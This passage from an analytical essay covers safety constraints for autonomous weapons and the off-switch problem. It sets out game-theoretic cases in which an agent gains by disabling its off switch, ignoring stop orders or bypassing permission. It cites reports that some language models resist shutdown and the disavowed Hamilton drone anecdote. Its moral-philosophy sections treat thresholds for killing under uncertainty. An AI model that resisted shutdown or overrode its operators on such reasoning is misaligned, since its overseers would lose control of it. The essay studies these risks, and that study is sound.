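Better sensors would reduce unnecessary blocks but could not eliminate them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a safety rule tolerates some probability of failure, no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe agent alone, even with perfect knowledge of the state. The paper's example can be restated with two situations that arise equally often. Each offers an action that always ends in failure, and the rule tolerates failure in half of all missions. An agent that takes the action in only one situation stays within the limit, while an agent that takes it in both always fails. The shield acts on the current situation alone, so to stop the second agent it must block the action in at least one situation, and it will then also block an agent that would have taken the action only there and stayed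 within the limit.

A shield that tolerates no failure avoids this dilemma, but under uncertain perception, this kind of shield completed no runs on TaxiNet.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies appears to compare a shield with a penalty-trained agent when both rely on the same faulty estimates of how often the camera is wrong. The experiment by Carr and colleagues comes closest. Their shielded and unshielded agents faced the same uncertainty, and four of the six puzzles penalized the dangerous outcome. The shielded agents were clearly safer, but the published averages include the two puzzles without a penalty, the experiment did not vary the penalties to see whether larger ones would have worked, and the shield's list of possibilities was correct.

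Scarbro and Mangal trained the agent in their 2026 comparison with a reward of 10 points for finishing safely and a penalty of 10 for failing, but their tables give no results for that agent without a shield. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the agent's success on Refuel, where it completed 97 percent of runs with the crudest shield, came from the shield and how much from training.

Designers can also adjust the penalty automatically during training, increasing it while the agent breaks the rule too often and reducing it otherwise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any particular time. That criticism is fair, but a shield's guarantee also fails when the error rates it relies on are wrong.

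A useful experiment would give both agents the same camera software and test data, then change the camera's actual error rates without giving either agent the new rates. Researchers would vary the penalty for one agent and β for the other, and count missed and false aborts separately. The scoring would also have to penalize getting stuck, because otherwise a shield that permits nothing would easily score best.

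## Agents that judge whether an order to stop should be followed

Shields and command rules do not depend on the operator's reason for stopping a weapon. Some researchers have studied agents that instead treat an order to stop as evidence about what the operator wants. Such an agent would usually obey, because a person who presses an off switch probably has a reason, but it could disregard an order from a confused operator or an enemy.

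### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.
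- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by staying on unless that benefits the human. However, the robot is uncertain about what is best for the human.

Suppose the robot is a munition and the action is an attack. In 90 percent of missions the attack is worth 20 to the operator. In the other 10 percent the soldiers at the target have surrendered, and the attack is worth −80. If the munition attacks at once, the average value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80, or 10. If it waits, the operator allows the good attacks and stops the bad ones, so the average is 0.9 × 20, or 18, which is 8 more than attacking at once.

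With a human who always makes the right choice, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the robot's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

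The robot has a reason to leave the switch working only if it is uncertain of U. If it is certain, it has nothing to learn from the human's choice, and it does better by disabling the switch if the human might choose wrongly. An ordinary learning agent whose designers have given it a fixed score to maximise is in this position.

People do make mistakes, so the same paper also considers a human who allows an action with probability

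1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The larger β is, the closer the operator's choice is to a coin toss. If β is 20, the operator stops 27 percent of the good attacks and allows 2 percent of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 13.0, still more than the 10 from attacking at once. If β is 50, the operator stops 40 percent of the good attacks and allows 17 percent of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth only 9.4, so the munition does better to attack without asking. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

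If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the true value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

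A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledge that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, as a munition with a good camera could, it might prefer to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

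The game also assumes that the human's decision reaches the robot intact. If the human presses the switch, the robot turns off, and nothing else can turn it off.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters, but a real operator may know about a ceasefire without knowing what the munition's camera shows. Information was split in a similar way at Kunduz, where the aircrew had the aim point and the no-strike list was on the ground. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side only part of the information. They show that the agent may then have reason to act without asking, even if the human always reasons well.

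Their main example is an assistant that deletes files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version but not the other, and only the assistant knows which kind it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it scores 0:

| Human's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
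|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A human with version 1.0 does not know which code the assistant has. Running the code would give her +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses and gets 0. A human with version 2.0 would get −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.

The best joint policy is for the assistant to run the code for 1.0 without asking, and to ask only about the code for 2.0. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The assistant sometimes runs code that fails, losing 1 point, but it also gains the 3 points that a cautious human would have turned down. A human who understands the policy can also infer from being asked that the code is for 2.0.

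If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. An agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask. However, the agent does not always defer more as the human learns more.

A second example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again all equally likely:

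| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the system could be 1.0 or 1.1, either type of code loses points on average, so she refuses. She agrees when the version is 2.0. The assistant does best by asking every time, and the average payoff is 1.

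If the human can see the whole version number, she can agree on version 1.1, where type B gains more than type A loses, and refuse only on 1.0. Asking about type A code then makes a difference only on version 1.0, where she would refuse code worth 1 point because it might be type B and lose her 5 points. The assistant therefore does best to run type A code without asking. The human's better information raises the average payoff to 4/3 and leads the assistant to defer less. If the assistant still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

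An agent can also defer less when it has less information. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that asks before acting unless there are many bugs. If it can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many", it acts without asking in both cases.

A limited ability to send messages can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, the agent may observe one of three things. If it can send no messages, it always asks. If it can send one of two messages, it can use them for the two observations the human most needs to know about, and act alone on the third. Those two observations can be arbitrarily rare, so the agent may almost never ask. With three messages, it can report everything and once again always asks. (With the paper's payoffs, always asking and using one message for two of the observations scores the same, 39/4. Slightly reducing the losses from acting on the third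 observation breaks the tie in favor of acting alone, so the conclusion still holds.) A munition whose jammed link carries only a few bits might be in the middle case, able to report some of its observations but not all.

Acting without asking gives the best average payoff in these examples, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may leave out some of what people care about. An army may want a person to approve every strike even if this lowers the average payoff. Garber and colleagues also assume that there is a single decision and that consulting a human takes no time or effort, and they do not know how often real situations resemble their examples.

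### A channel that loses or forges the order

Neither version of the game includes a faulty radio link. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as a message from the human to the robot, so that message is a natural place to add the fault. The following calculation extends the published model and is not a result from these papers.

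Take the same munition, with attacks worth 20 in 90 percent of missions and −80 in the rest. It announces its attack and goes ahead unless it receives an order to stop. The link loses a fraction d of the operator's orders. In a fraction f of the missions where the operator wants the attack, the munition receives a forged order. If it obeys every order it receives, its average payoff is

18(1 − f) − 8d

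If it ignores every order, the average is 10, as before. Obeying is therefore better when

8(1 − d) > 18f

The left side is the harm that genuine orders prevent, and the right side is the value that forged orders destroy.

| Link | Orders lost | Forged orders | Payoff if it obeys | Payoff if it ignores orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Jammed | 60 percent | 0 | 13.2 | 10 |
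| Spoofed | 0 | 50 percent | 9 | 10 |
| Jammed and spoofed | 60 percent | 50 percent | 4.2 | 10 |

Lost stop orders alone never justify ignoring the ones that arrive. Forged orders, as in the earlier example of a spoofed link, justify it once they appear in more than 44 percent of the missions that should go ahead. If the enemy also jams 60 percent of genuine orders, this threshold falls to 18 percent.

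In the last row, an order to stop is evidence in favour of attacking. Of 1,000 missions, a genuine order arrives in 40 and a forged one in 450, so the operator wants to stop in only 8 percent of the missions where an order arrives, compared with 12 percent of those where none does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a switch that a person presses from a lightning strike that turns the robot off at random. A forged order can be worse than a random shutdown, because the enemy has most reason to send it when the attack would succeed.

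The result changes if the munition needs permission to attack. Suppose that the operator sends an approval whenever the attack should go ahead, that nobody forges approvals, and that the link loses a fraction d of them. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − d). On a link that loses 60 percent of messages, that is 7.2, less than the 10 from attacking without approval. Jamming alone can now make bypassing the operator the higher-scoring choice, which it could not do when silence meant "continue". A permission rule is the more cautious default, but an agent that maximises its score has more to gain by bypassing it. Engineers would therefore have to enforce the rule from outside the agent's score, as a shield does.

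An unreliable link also changes how the agent would resist. In the original game, the switch takes effect as soon as the human presses it, so a robot can resist only by disabling it beforehand. A munition that decides whether to follow an order after receiving it can disregard the order, so it has no need to damage its receiver. A hardware inspection would therefore find a working radio and an intact off switch even if the munition would disregard an order to stop.

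### The case for judgement

Some argue that an agent should be able to disobey because people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driverless car that should hand over control when its owner thinks it is driving too fast in the snow, but not when a child accidentally turns on manual mode. Similarly, an operator may recall the wrong munition.

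In a model by Milli and colleagues, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or comfort for a car. The human knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from the orders. They prove that a robot that makes the best possible inference does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better unless the human always gives the best order. This is because the robot can always comply, and departs from an order only when it expects another action to be better.

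A robot can gain such an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned the human's preferences, until it followed only those that were the best choice. The more erratic the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgement. But the robot also learned less about an erratic human's preferences from her orders, so it took longer to learn when to disobey.

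These results hold only if the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues call the extra reward from disobedience the "autonomy advantage", and warn that it can become the "rebellion regret" if the model is wrong.

They tested this by changing the number of features in the robot's model. A robot with irrelevant extra features followed more orders than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that lacked some features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had always complied. They therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

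Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the human's preferences. The theoretically best robot starts with a prior belief about those preferences, which may outweigh her first order. A simpler robot uses maximum likelihood, adopting the preferences that best explain the orders so far. It follows the first order whenever any preferences in its model could justify that order. Its behavior also doesn't change if its designers misjudge how erratic the human is, whereas the theoretically best robot's behavior may.

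Milli and colleagues use this property to detect a bad model. Their robot obeys all of the first ten orders and checks whether its model, applied to each order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing from the model, this robot did better than one without the check.

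A munition gets perhaps one recall in its life, so it cannot learn this way in flight. Its developers could run the check on recalls from exercises and, if its model would have rejected some of them, make the software obey every authenticated recall. But exercise planners choose the reasons for these recalls, and they are likely to choose reasons that the designers also thought of.

### How a wrong model explains away a genuine order

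Suppose a munition's model includes the value of the target, nearby civilians and the remaining fuel, but not surrender. The camera shows tanks in an open field, which gives no reason to stop under the model. If the operator then sends a recall because the crews have surrendered, the software can attribute the order only to a mistake by the operator or to an enemy sending it.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose as before that the operator has a reason to stop in 10 percent of missions, but the software puts the chance at 0.1 percent because it cannot represent most of the reasons. The link delivers 98 percent of genuine recalls, and a false recall arrives in 1 percent of the other missions. When a recall arrives, the chance that it is genuine is 92 percent, but the software calculates 9 percent. Because the munition aborts only above 20 percent, it continues the mission. Over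 1,000 missions it misses all 100 genuine aborts, while a command rule would miss 2 and cause 9 false aborts.

The agent on the spoofed link also ignored every recall, but it did so because most of them were false. Here nearly all of them are genuine, and the operator can do little to make the munition abort. If the software treats false recalls as unrelated accidents, a second recall raises its estimate to 91 percent, and it aborts. If it attributes both to the same enemy transmitter, the second recall doesn't change the estimate. Worse, operators often most need a recall for reasons that the model leaves out, since software that could detect the surrender might have aborted without one.

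Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the off-switch game. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a wrong prior belief about the human's values or rationality can keep resisting correction, even in a framework designed to make it defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human sometimes errs, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. An overconfident model of those preferences removes that uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the original result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

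Designers can avoid this reliance on uncertainty by ranking obedience above everything else. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that uses a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares actions on the most important criterion first and considers the next only to break ties. This is still a hard constraint, so the munition would still have to recognise the order to stop.

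*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, that agents honour shutdown requests in specified circumstances instead of always. This would let the car refuse the child's request, as it should. For a munition, the designers might require obedience to any recall with a valid signature. If they added "unless the operator is mistaken", the software would again have to judge the operator, and an error in its model could lead it to disregard the order.

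Milli and colleagues favour robots that eventually judge orders for themselves, but think that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. For a munition, this seems right when a false abort would only lose the mission. It is less clearly right when the munition has nowhere safe to come down or troops depend on the strike, because obeying a forged recall could then kill people too.

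### Resistance in language models, and a drone that never flew

The results above come from mathematics and small simulations, but there is also some evidence from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), report that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced models to resist shutdown. Clearer wording can remove doubt about what an instruction means, but not about whether it is genuine.

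The best-known story about a weapon that resisted its operator is not evidence. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in the UK. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) recounts the Society's initial report, in which Hamilton described a simulation of an AI-controlled drone assigned to destroy air defence missile sites. In the simulation, a human operator made the final decision on each strike, and the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. After training that penalised this, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

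Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that he called the simulation a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place.

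Nobody trained this drone, so the story is evidence only of what its inventor expected. Hamilton may be right that the outcome is plausible, since an agent with a fixed scoring rule can gain by disabling its off switch. But the story omits the most important detail, which is what the drone's software does when it receives no reply. Destroying the tower would help the drone only if it could fire without a reply. If the software locked the weapons until approval arrived, destroying the tower would remove the drone's only way of getting that approval.

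## The skier who may be innocent: absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

A weapon that must obey every genuine order to stop still needs an abort threshold for orders that may not be genuine. Absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, raises a similar problem in moral philosophy. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) illustrates it with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting the skier, who may be trying to kill them or may not know they are there.

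Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, discusses a version of the case in which the marksman believes he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save others but must never kill an innocent person, even one who is unknowingly about to cause deaths. But Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that many absolutists would let the marksman shoot an innocent skier in these circumstances. He prefers the example of a criminal court, because the ban on punishing innocent people is much less controversial.

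Philosophers distinguish what a person ought to do given the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs. One will relieve her patient's skin complaint, one will cure it completely, and one will kill him, but she cannot tell the last two apart. She should presumably prescribe the first, although she knows it is not the best of the three. Similarly, a marksman who is unsure whether a skier is innocent needs a rule for cases of doubt as well as the rule "never shoot an innocent skier."

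### When any doubt forbids the shot

The most cautious rule forbids shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. But almost nothing is completely certain, so a rule like this would forbid nearly everything. Huemer makes the same objection to an absolute duty to keep promises. Anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten, so every option would be wrong. Courts could not convict anyone either if they had to avoid any chance of punishing an innocent person. The opposite rule, which forbids shooting only if the skier is certainly innocent, would almost never apply.

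The same difficulty appears if we write the prohibition as a score. Tarsney borrows a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele in which breaking an absolute duty scores minus infinity and fulfilling one scores plus infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of minus infinity makes the average score minus infinity, so a shot at a skier who is almost certainly guilty scores as badly as a shot at one who is certainly innocent. Every option also probably has some chance of breaking a duty and some of fulfilling one. The average is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the model can't rank the options.

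Most of the debate has therefore been about thresholds. Under a threshold rule, the marksman may shoot to save the ten if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some figure, such as 10 percent, and must not shoot if it is higher. Critics object that any such figure is arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable when a 28 percent chance is forbidden.

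### An argument for one half

Tarsney's own answer uses a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first would pay more if the coin landed heads. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have to choose a dominated option.

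Tarsney applies the principle to a possible promise. The same reasoning works for the skier if we treat saving the ten as an ordinary good that ranks below an absolute duty. Let p be the chance that the skier is innocent. The table lists the outcomes from best to worst.

| Outcome | Chance of doing at least this well by holding fire | Chance of doing at least this well by shooting |
|---|---|---|
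| An innocent skier lives | p | 0 |
| A guilty skier dies and the ten live | p | 1 − p |
| A guilty skier lives and the ten die | 1 | 1 − p |
| An innocent skier dies | 1 | 1 |

Holding fire dominates shooting when p, the probability that the skier is innocent, is at least 50 percent. Below that, neither option dominates. The threshold falls if the shot might not prevent the avalanche. If there is a one-in-three chance that the avalanche will come down even after the shot, holding fire dominates when p is at least 40 percent.

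This shows that a threshold need not be arbitrary, but 50 percent is very lax for a rule against killing. Tarsney concedes that a judge who absolutely must not punish the innocent should not convict a defendant who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. He treats the result as a minimum level of caution, so absolutists can still argue for more on other grounds. The principle also sets the same threshold for killing someone as for telling a white lie.

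### Two skiers below the threshold

Jackson and Smith's main objection to thresholds involves a second skier, coming down another path towards a different group of ten. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and each skier has an 8 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits each shot on its own. But if the marksman shoots both skiers, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4 percent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

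Changing the threshold would not remove the conflict. With a threshold of t, the conflict arises for two skiers whenever each one's chance of innocence is between 1 − √(1 − t) and t. For a threshold of 10 percent, that range is 5.1 to 10 percent. With twenty skiers and the same threshold, the range starts at about 0.5 percent.

Two acts can be fine separately but disastrous together if one changes what the other will do. Huemer gives the example of a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if she cuts both. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on the other's guilt or on the people in his path. Huemer thinks that if each of two acts is right whether or not someone does the other, it must be right to do both.

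### Adding up the risks

An absolutist could deny that the two shots are morally independent. On this view, shooting one skier uses up most of the marksman's permitted risk, so he must let the other go.

Huemer tests this reply on the courts. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and judges convict only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, or 0.01 percent, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. If every convicted defendant had exactly a 0.01 percent chance of being innocent, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would still pass 10 percent after 1,054 convictions, and the country would have to stop punishing people.

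It also matters whose risks count. If everyone's risks count, each conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only a person's own risks count, the standard of proof depends on who is judging. Huemer describes one jury that may convict at 95 percent certainty and another that must acquit unless it is 99 percent certain, because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent.

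### Judging each shot by itself

Tarsney instead assesses each choice separately. He argues that this fits the spirit of absolutism. An absolutist will not tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, so she already refuses to add up her violations across choices. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because he may shoot each one, and the 15.4 percent is irrelevant.

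Jackson and Smith respond with a case in which the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 15.4 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and it would be strange to forbid it while permitting him to kill them with two separate shots.

Tarsney replies that one movement can carry out two choices. He imagines a machine with four buttons. Pressing the first tells a friend a white lie, pressing the second steals $1,000 from a company for charity, pressing the third does both, and pressing the fourth does neither. Someone who presses the third button has decided two moral questions with one press. Likewise, the marksman decides separately about each skier, however many bullets he uses.

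The reply fails if the marksman cannot hit one skier without hitting the other. Shooting both is then a single choice, which the rule forbids. He may therefore fire a bullet through both skiers only if he could also have shot them separately, even though the bullet, the risk and the people saved are the same in both cases. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" and accepts it as a drawback of his view.

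He accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. A thousand people in different places could then each run such a risk. It seems one person could also run all thousand risks over her lifetime, at once with a thousand buttons, or with a master button that presses the rest. The chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be 99.996 percent. The next step is to remove the separate buttons, leaving only the master button. Finally, suppose she learns that exactly ten of the thousand people she would put at risk are innocent, and then learns their names. If every step is allowed, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false.

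An absolutist has to draw the line somewhere, and Tarsney draws it where there are no longer separate buttons, which he considers the least implausible place. Drawing it where she learns the names would be harder to defend, since it would let her kill innocent people as long as she avoided finding out who they were.

### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by asking whom the prohibition protects. If it rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the marksman should compare the threshold with the risk to each skier, not with the chance that he wrongs at least one of them. Each skier has an 8 percent chance of being innocent and killed, whether or not the marksman also shoots the other. Both shots are therefore permissible, whether he uses one bullet or two. The same reasoning explains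 how courts can be permissible even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people, since they can keep the risk to any particular person small.

Huemer replies with three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He again assumes a threshold of 10 percent.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Innocent deaths on average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
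| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1 percent | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building where all 500 people are non-combatants or all are combatants | 10 percent | 50 | Permitted |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it | 10 percent | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

The rule permits the certain killing of a million innocent people and forbids a tactic that would probably kill none. Its defenders could argue that once the computer has picked a city, the people there face certain death and can object to the launch. But Huemer's computer picks the city and launches the missile without any further decision. The rule's defenders could also limit the total number of people wronged, but that would bring back the problem of combining risks.

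The reply also fails if two separate acts endanger the same person, because each act could stay below the threshold while the two together exceeded it. Huemer admits that this problem is less troubling, because such cases are rarer than cases involving different people.

### Forbidding only what someone knows or intends

Perhaps the prohibition concerns what the agent knows rather than the outcome. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to *knowingly* punish someone for a crime he did not commit. A judge who convicts on good evidence does not do that, even if the defendant turns out to be innocent. But a government that sets up a court system knows that the courts will punish some innocent people, so Huemer argues that Anscombe's principle threatens to forbid the whole system. An absolutist could answer that the government knows only that some innocent people will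 be punished, not which ones. But that distinction looked very weak in the earlier case, when the person with the master button learned the names.

Under a stricter version, the marksman may shoot only if he knows that the skier is guilty. Tarsney attributes a view of this kind to Yoaav Isaacs. If knowing something requires being confident of it above some level, as many philosophers think, this version still depends on a threshold.

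Other absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, assuming that people can at least be certain of their own intentions. Jackson and Smith deny that they can. Huemer adds that this certainty would not help, because the marksman certainly intends to kill the skier and is unsure only whether the skier is innocent. The prohibition also cannot apply only to someone who wants his victim to be innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could then escape it by saying that he would have been equally happy if everyone in the city had been a soldier.

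Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the whole practice of multiplying a probability by the seriousness of a wrong. That calculation makes sense for someone trying to maximize some value, but many absolutists think that moral rules govern acts. In his view, a change in risk can change which act a person is performing. Killing someone, seriously endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and each can have its own rule. One of his sample rules forbids endangering a life except to secure a very significant good.

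This approach has an advantage when there is time to find out more. A host who suspects that a dinner guest is vegetarian should ask her rather than calculate whether the chance is high enough to bother. Likewise, someone who is about to shoot a terrorist and sees another person beside him has to find out whether that person is a bodyguard or a passer-by. A threshold rule by itself would let the shooter fire as soon as the probability that the person was a passer-by was low enough.

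It helps less when nobody can find out whether the skier is innocent. If a man has forgotten what he promised his wife through no fault of his own and cannot ask her, Tenenbaum thinks the duty to keep the promise no longer applies, although related duties may. By the same reasoning, a marksman who cannot check would be deciding whether to endanger someone who may be innocent, rather than whether to kill an innocent person. The rule against endangering such a person has an exception for very significant goods, and saving ten lives surely qualifies. In cases of doubt, the absolute prohibition would then be replaced by a rule that depends on what the shot would achieve.

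The boundaries between these kinds of act are also vague. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that a tiny reduction in risk, such as aiming a millimetre further from a bystander, cannot by itself make a forbidden shot permissible. But many tiny reductions add up to a large one, so he has to allow that in some cases it is indeterminate whether the shot is permissible. A person can accept this indeterminacy, but a program must still either fire or hold in those cases.

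### Thresholds that move with the stakes

A threshold could instead depend on how much good the act would do. Suppose it rises by one percentage point for each life saved. The marksman may then run a 10 percent risk to save ten people and a 20 percent risk to save twenty, so he may shoot both skiers at a combined risk of 15.4 percent, and the conflict disappears. But if a hundred people are in the skier's path, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and the marksman may shoot a skier he knows to be innocent.

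To keep the prohibition absolute, the threshold must stop rising somewhere. If it stops at 50 percent, the marksman may shoot up to eight skiers who each have an 8 percent chance of being innocent. With nine, the chance that at least one is innocent is 53 percent, and the earlier conflict arises again.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes the underlying difficulty. If some amount of good can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, it seems a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk, and there is no obvious place for this reasoning to stop before the violation is certain.

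Huemer concludes that nothing should stop it. He would give the prohibition a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the skier is innocent, much as the weighing agent compares the chance of a recall with R/L. If killing an innocent person is as bad as losing 100 lives, an 8 percent chance of doing so counts as 8 lives, against the ten that the shot saves. Shooting both skiers counts as 16 lives against 20 saved, so the two shots are permissible separately and together. This view also allows the marksman to shoot a skier he knows to be innocent if 101 people are in danger. Huemer accepts that implication, and doubts that any evidence favors absolutism over this more moderate view.

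Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, tries to keep the prohibition while avoiding this consequence. He proves that absolutists cannot succeed if they judge each act only by its own features, without comparing it with the alternatives. Such a theory needs a fixed limit on risk, so it faces the problem of the two skiers. It also forbids every option when all of them exceed the limit, even if one is plainly better, much as a shield can block both an attack and a diversion.

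Lee-Stronach offers two rules that do compare the options. One ranks avoiding wrongs strictly above doing good, so that benefits only break ties. This rule always permits something, because some option always has the least expected wrong. But it is extremely strict, as one of Tenenbaum's examples shows. A driver can get food to a starving town in time only by crossing fields where children sometimes play. During the harvest they are almost certainly not there, and Tenenbaum finds it plausible that the driver is then required to cross. Unless failing to deliver the food counts as a wrong of the same rank, the rule would forbid crossing because of the tiny remaining risk.

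Under the other rule, the value of doing good levels off when it is weighed against a wrong. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as 100 and the value of saving lives can never exceed 10. Then no number of lives saved can justify a risk above 10 percent of killing an innocent person. If the first ten lives count as 9 and the next ten add only 0.9, the marksman's options are as follows.

| Choice | Value of the lives saved | Expected wrong | Total |
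|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither skier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Shoot both | 9.9 | 16 | −6.1 |

The rule is consistent, but it requires the marksman to shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people, although nothing distinguishes the two groups at risk. Lee-Stronach recognises that absolutists must explain why saving someone should be worth less because others benefit too. His answer, which he traces to Kant, is that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong in the process. That explains why a benefit should count for less when someone obtains it by killing an innocent person, but it explains less clearly why the second group's lives should count for less than the first's.

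### A rule for doubt

None of these replies lets the marksman act on the prohibition alone. He also needs a rule for when he doesn't know whether the skier is innocent, and this rule cannot be absolute in the same way. "Never kill an innocent person" holds whatever the killing would achieve. If the rule for uncertain cases ignored benefits just as completely, it would forbid him to add even a one-in-a-billion risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. Once he may run some risk, he has to decide how much, and the reason for running any is to save the people in the avalanche's path. An engineer makes the same kind of decision when setting the abort threshold of a hard constraint, even if the software never weighs risks against benefits after launch.

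## Rules for degraded conditions: US policy and the Geneva talks

An engineer who sets a weapon's abort threshold also has to follow military policy and the law of armed conflict. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

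### What the directive requires at the limits of an attack

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

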